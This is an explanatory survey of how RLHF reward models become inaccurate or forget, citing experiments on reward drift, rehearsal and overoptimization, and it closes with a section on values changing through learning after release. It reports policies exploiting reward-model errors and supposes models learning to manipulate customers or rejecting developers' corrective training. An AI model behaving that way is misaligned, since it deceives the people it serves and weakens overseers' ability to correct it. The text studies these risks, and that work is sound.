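In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model is trained with a reward model that has to stay accurate as the policy changes. People choose the better of two answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that a reward model should be accurate even in states the agent has never visited. Damage to the reward model is worse than damage to the policy, because an intact reward model can sometimes be used to retrain a broken policy.

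A fixed reward model cannot forget, but it can become inaccurate as the language model's answers change. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained the reward model on its original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current language model was more likely to produce. For a small summarization model, the share of summaries judged better than a reference rose from 62.9% to 73.6% without any new human judgements. The weighting may explain only part of this gain. In a single-run comparison, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, but keeping the old reward model and only changing the KL penalty's reference to a more recent version of the language model reached 67.5%.

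Other developers collect new comparisons and retrain in rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds in which Meta trained each reward model on all the comparisons available so far, a form of rehearsal. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, did the same for Meta's social chatbots and tested each reward model on every batch of data. Guessing would score 50% on these tests:

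| Latest data in training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The older reward models performed poorly on newer data, but the newer ones did not get worse on older data. Rehearsal did not prevent overoptimization, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. For the twelfth version of the chatbot, the reward model scored the new answers higher 70.7% of the time on user conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones, and one measure of user engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between these two win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

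In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared ways of using data from earlier rounds over four rounds of training, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. Training on the comparisons from every round worked best. Training on a sample from every round, no larger than a single round's data, did only slightly better than training on the latest round alone, so much of the benefit may have come from having more data. They also trained each reward model afresh from the same base model, so the experiment did not test whether a reward model forgets when trained on successive rounds.

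Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly with robots in *FLoRA*. They took a reward model for a task such as closing a drawer and fine-tuned it on a few hundred comparisons that expressed a new preference, such as closing the drawer from the right. The new model gave high rewards to only a narrow range of behaviour, and robots trained on it often did the original task badly. They call this catastrophic reward forgetting. When a simulated arm had to press a button, its return on the original task was 210 after ordinary fine-tuning, 1,035 with rehearsal, which included the original comparisons, and 1,044 with low-rank adaptation, which left the old weights fixed. Rehearsal did not always help. On the drawer task with 200 new comparisons, it gave a lower original-task return than ordinary fine-tuning.

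A reward model can also have gaps without having forgotten anything. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues trained reward models alongside agents in a two-room world where agents earned rewards for staying in the inner room. The agents spent little time in the outer room, so the reward models had little data from it and sometimes predicted high rewards there. The original agents still behaved well, but some new agents trained on the same reward models earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models removed the problem. An agent's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is accurate about places the agent avoids.

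### Values that change after release

Developers usually stop training a language model before they release it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a model that keeps learning could also change its values, meaning its goals and priorities rather than numerical estimates of reward. The essay describes three ways this could happen.

Developers can choose training data with safety in mind before release, but afterward the data come from whatever work the model does. A model rewarded for sales might learn to manipulate customers, as some salespeople do. A model that notices conflicts among its goals might replace them with a simpler principle, and a lasting memory would carry that conclusion into later conversations. Copies that share memories or weight updates could also spread a change to one another.

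The first of these has the most experimental support. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) finds that training a model for new tasks changes its earlier alignment unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning changes it most, while reinforcement learning has a smaller but still measurable effect. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), initially aligned agents moved towards unaligned behaviour as they learned from repeated interaction. The argument about reflection is more speculative, and other researchers disagree with it, as the essay notes. Such a change need not involve forgetting either, because a model could retain its old values and treat them as special cases of the new principle.

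The risk depends partly on how far updates can take a model from the version its developers tested. If that distance is unlimited, safety tests before release become less informative about the model people use. Developers can inspect a memory stored as text more easily than a change in the weights. Learning after release could also help developers correct a fault soon after discovering it. The essay suggests adding a little training on the model's intended character each day, which would be another form of rehearsal.

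Screening each experience by the agent's current values could slow unwanted changes, but it would also protect mistakes in those values. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated judge can entrench bad preferences. If an agent's values are wrong from the start, it may reject the experiences its developers provide to correct them.
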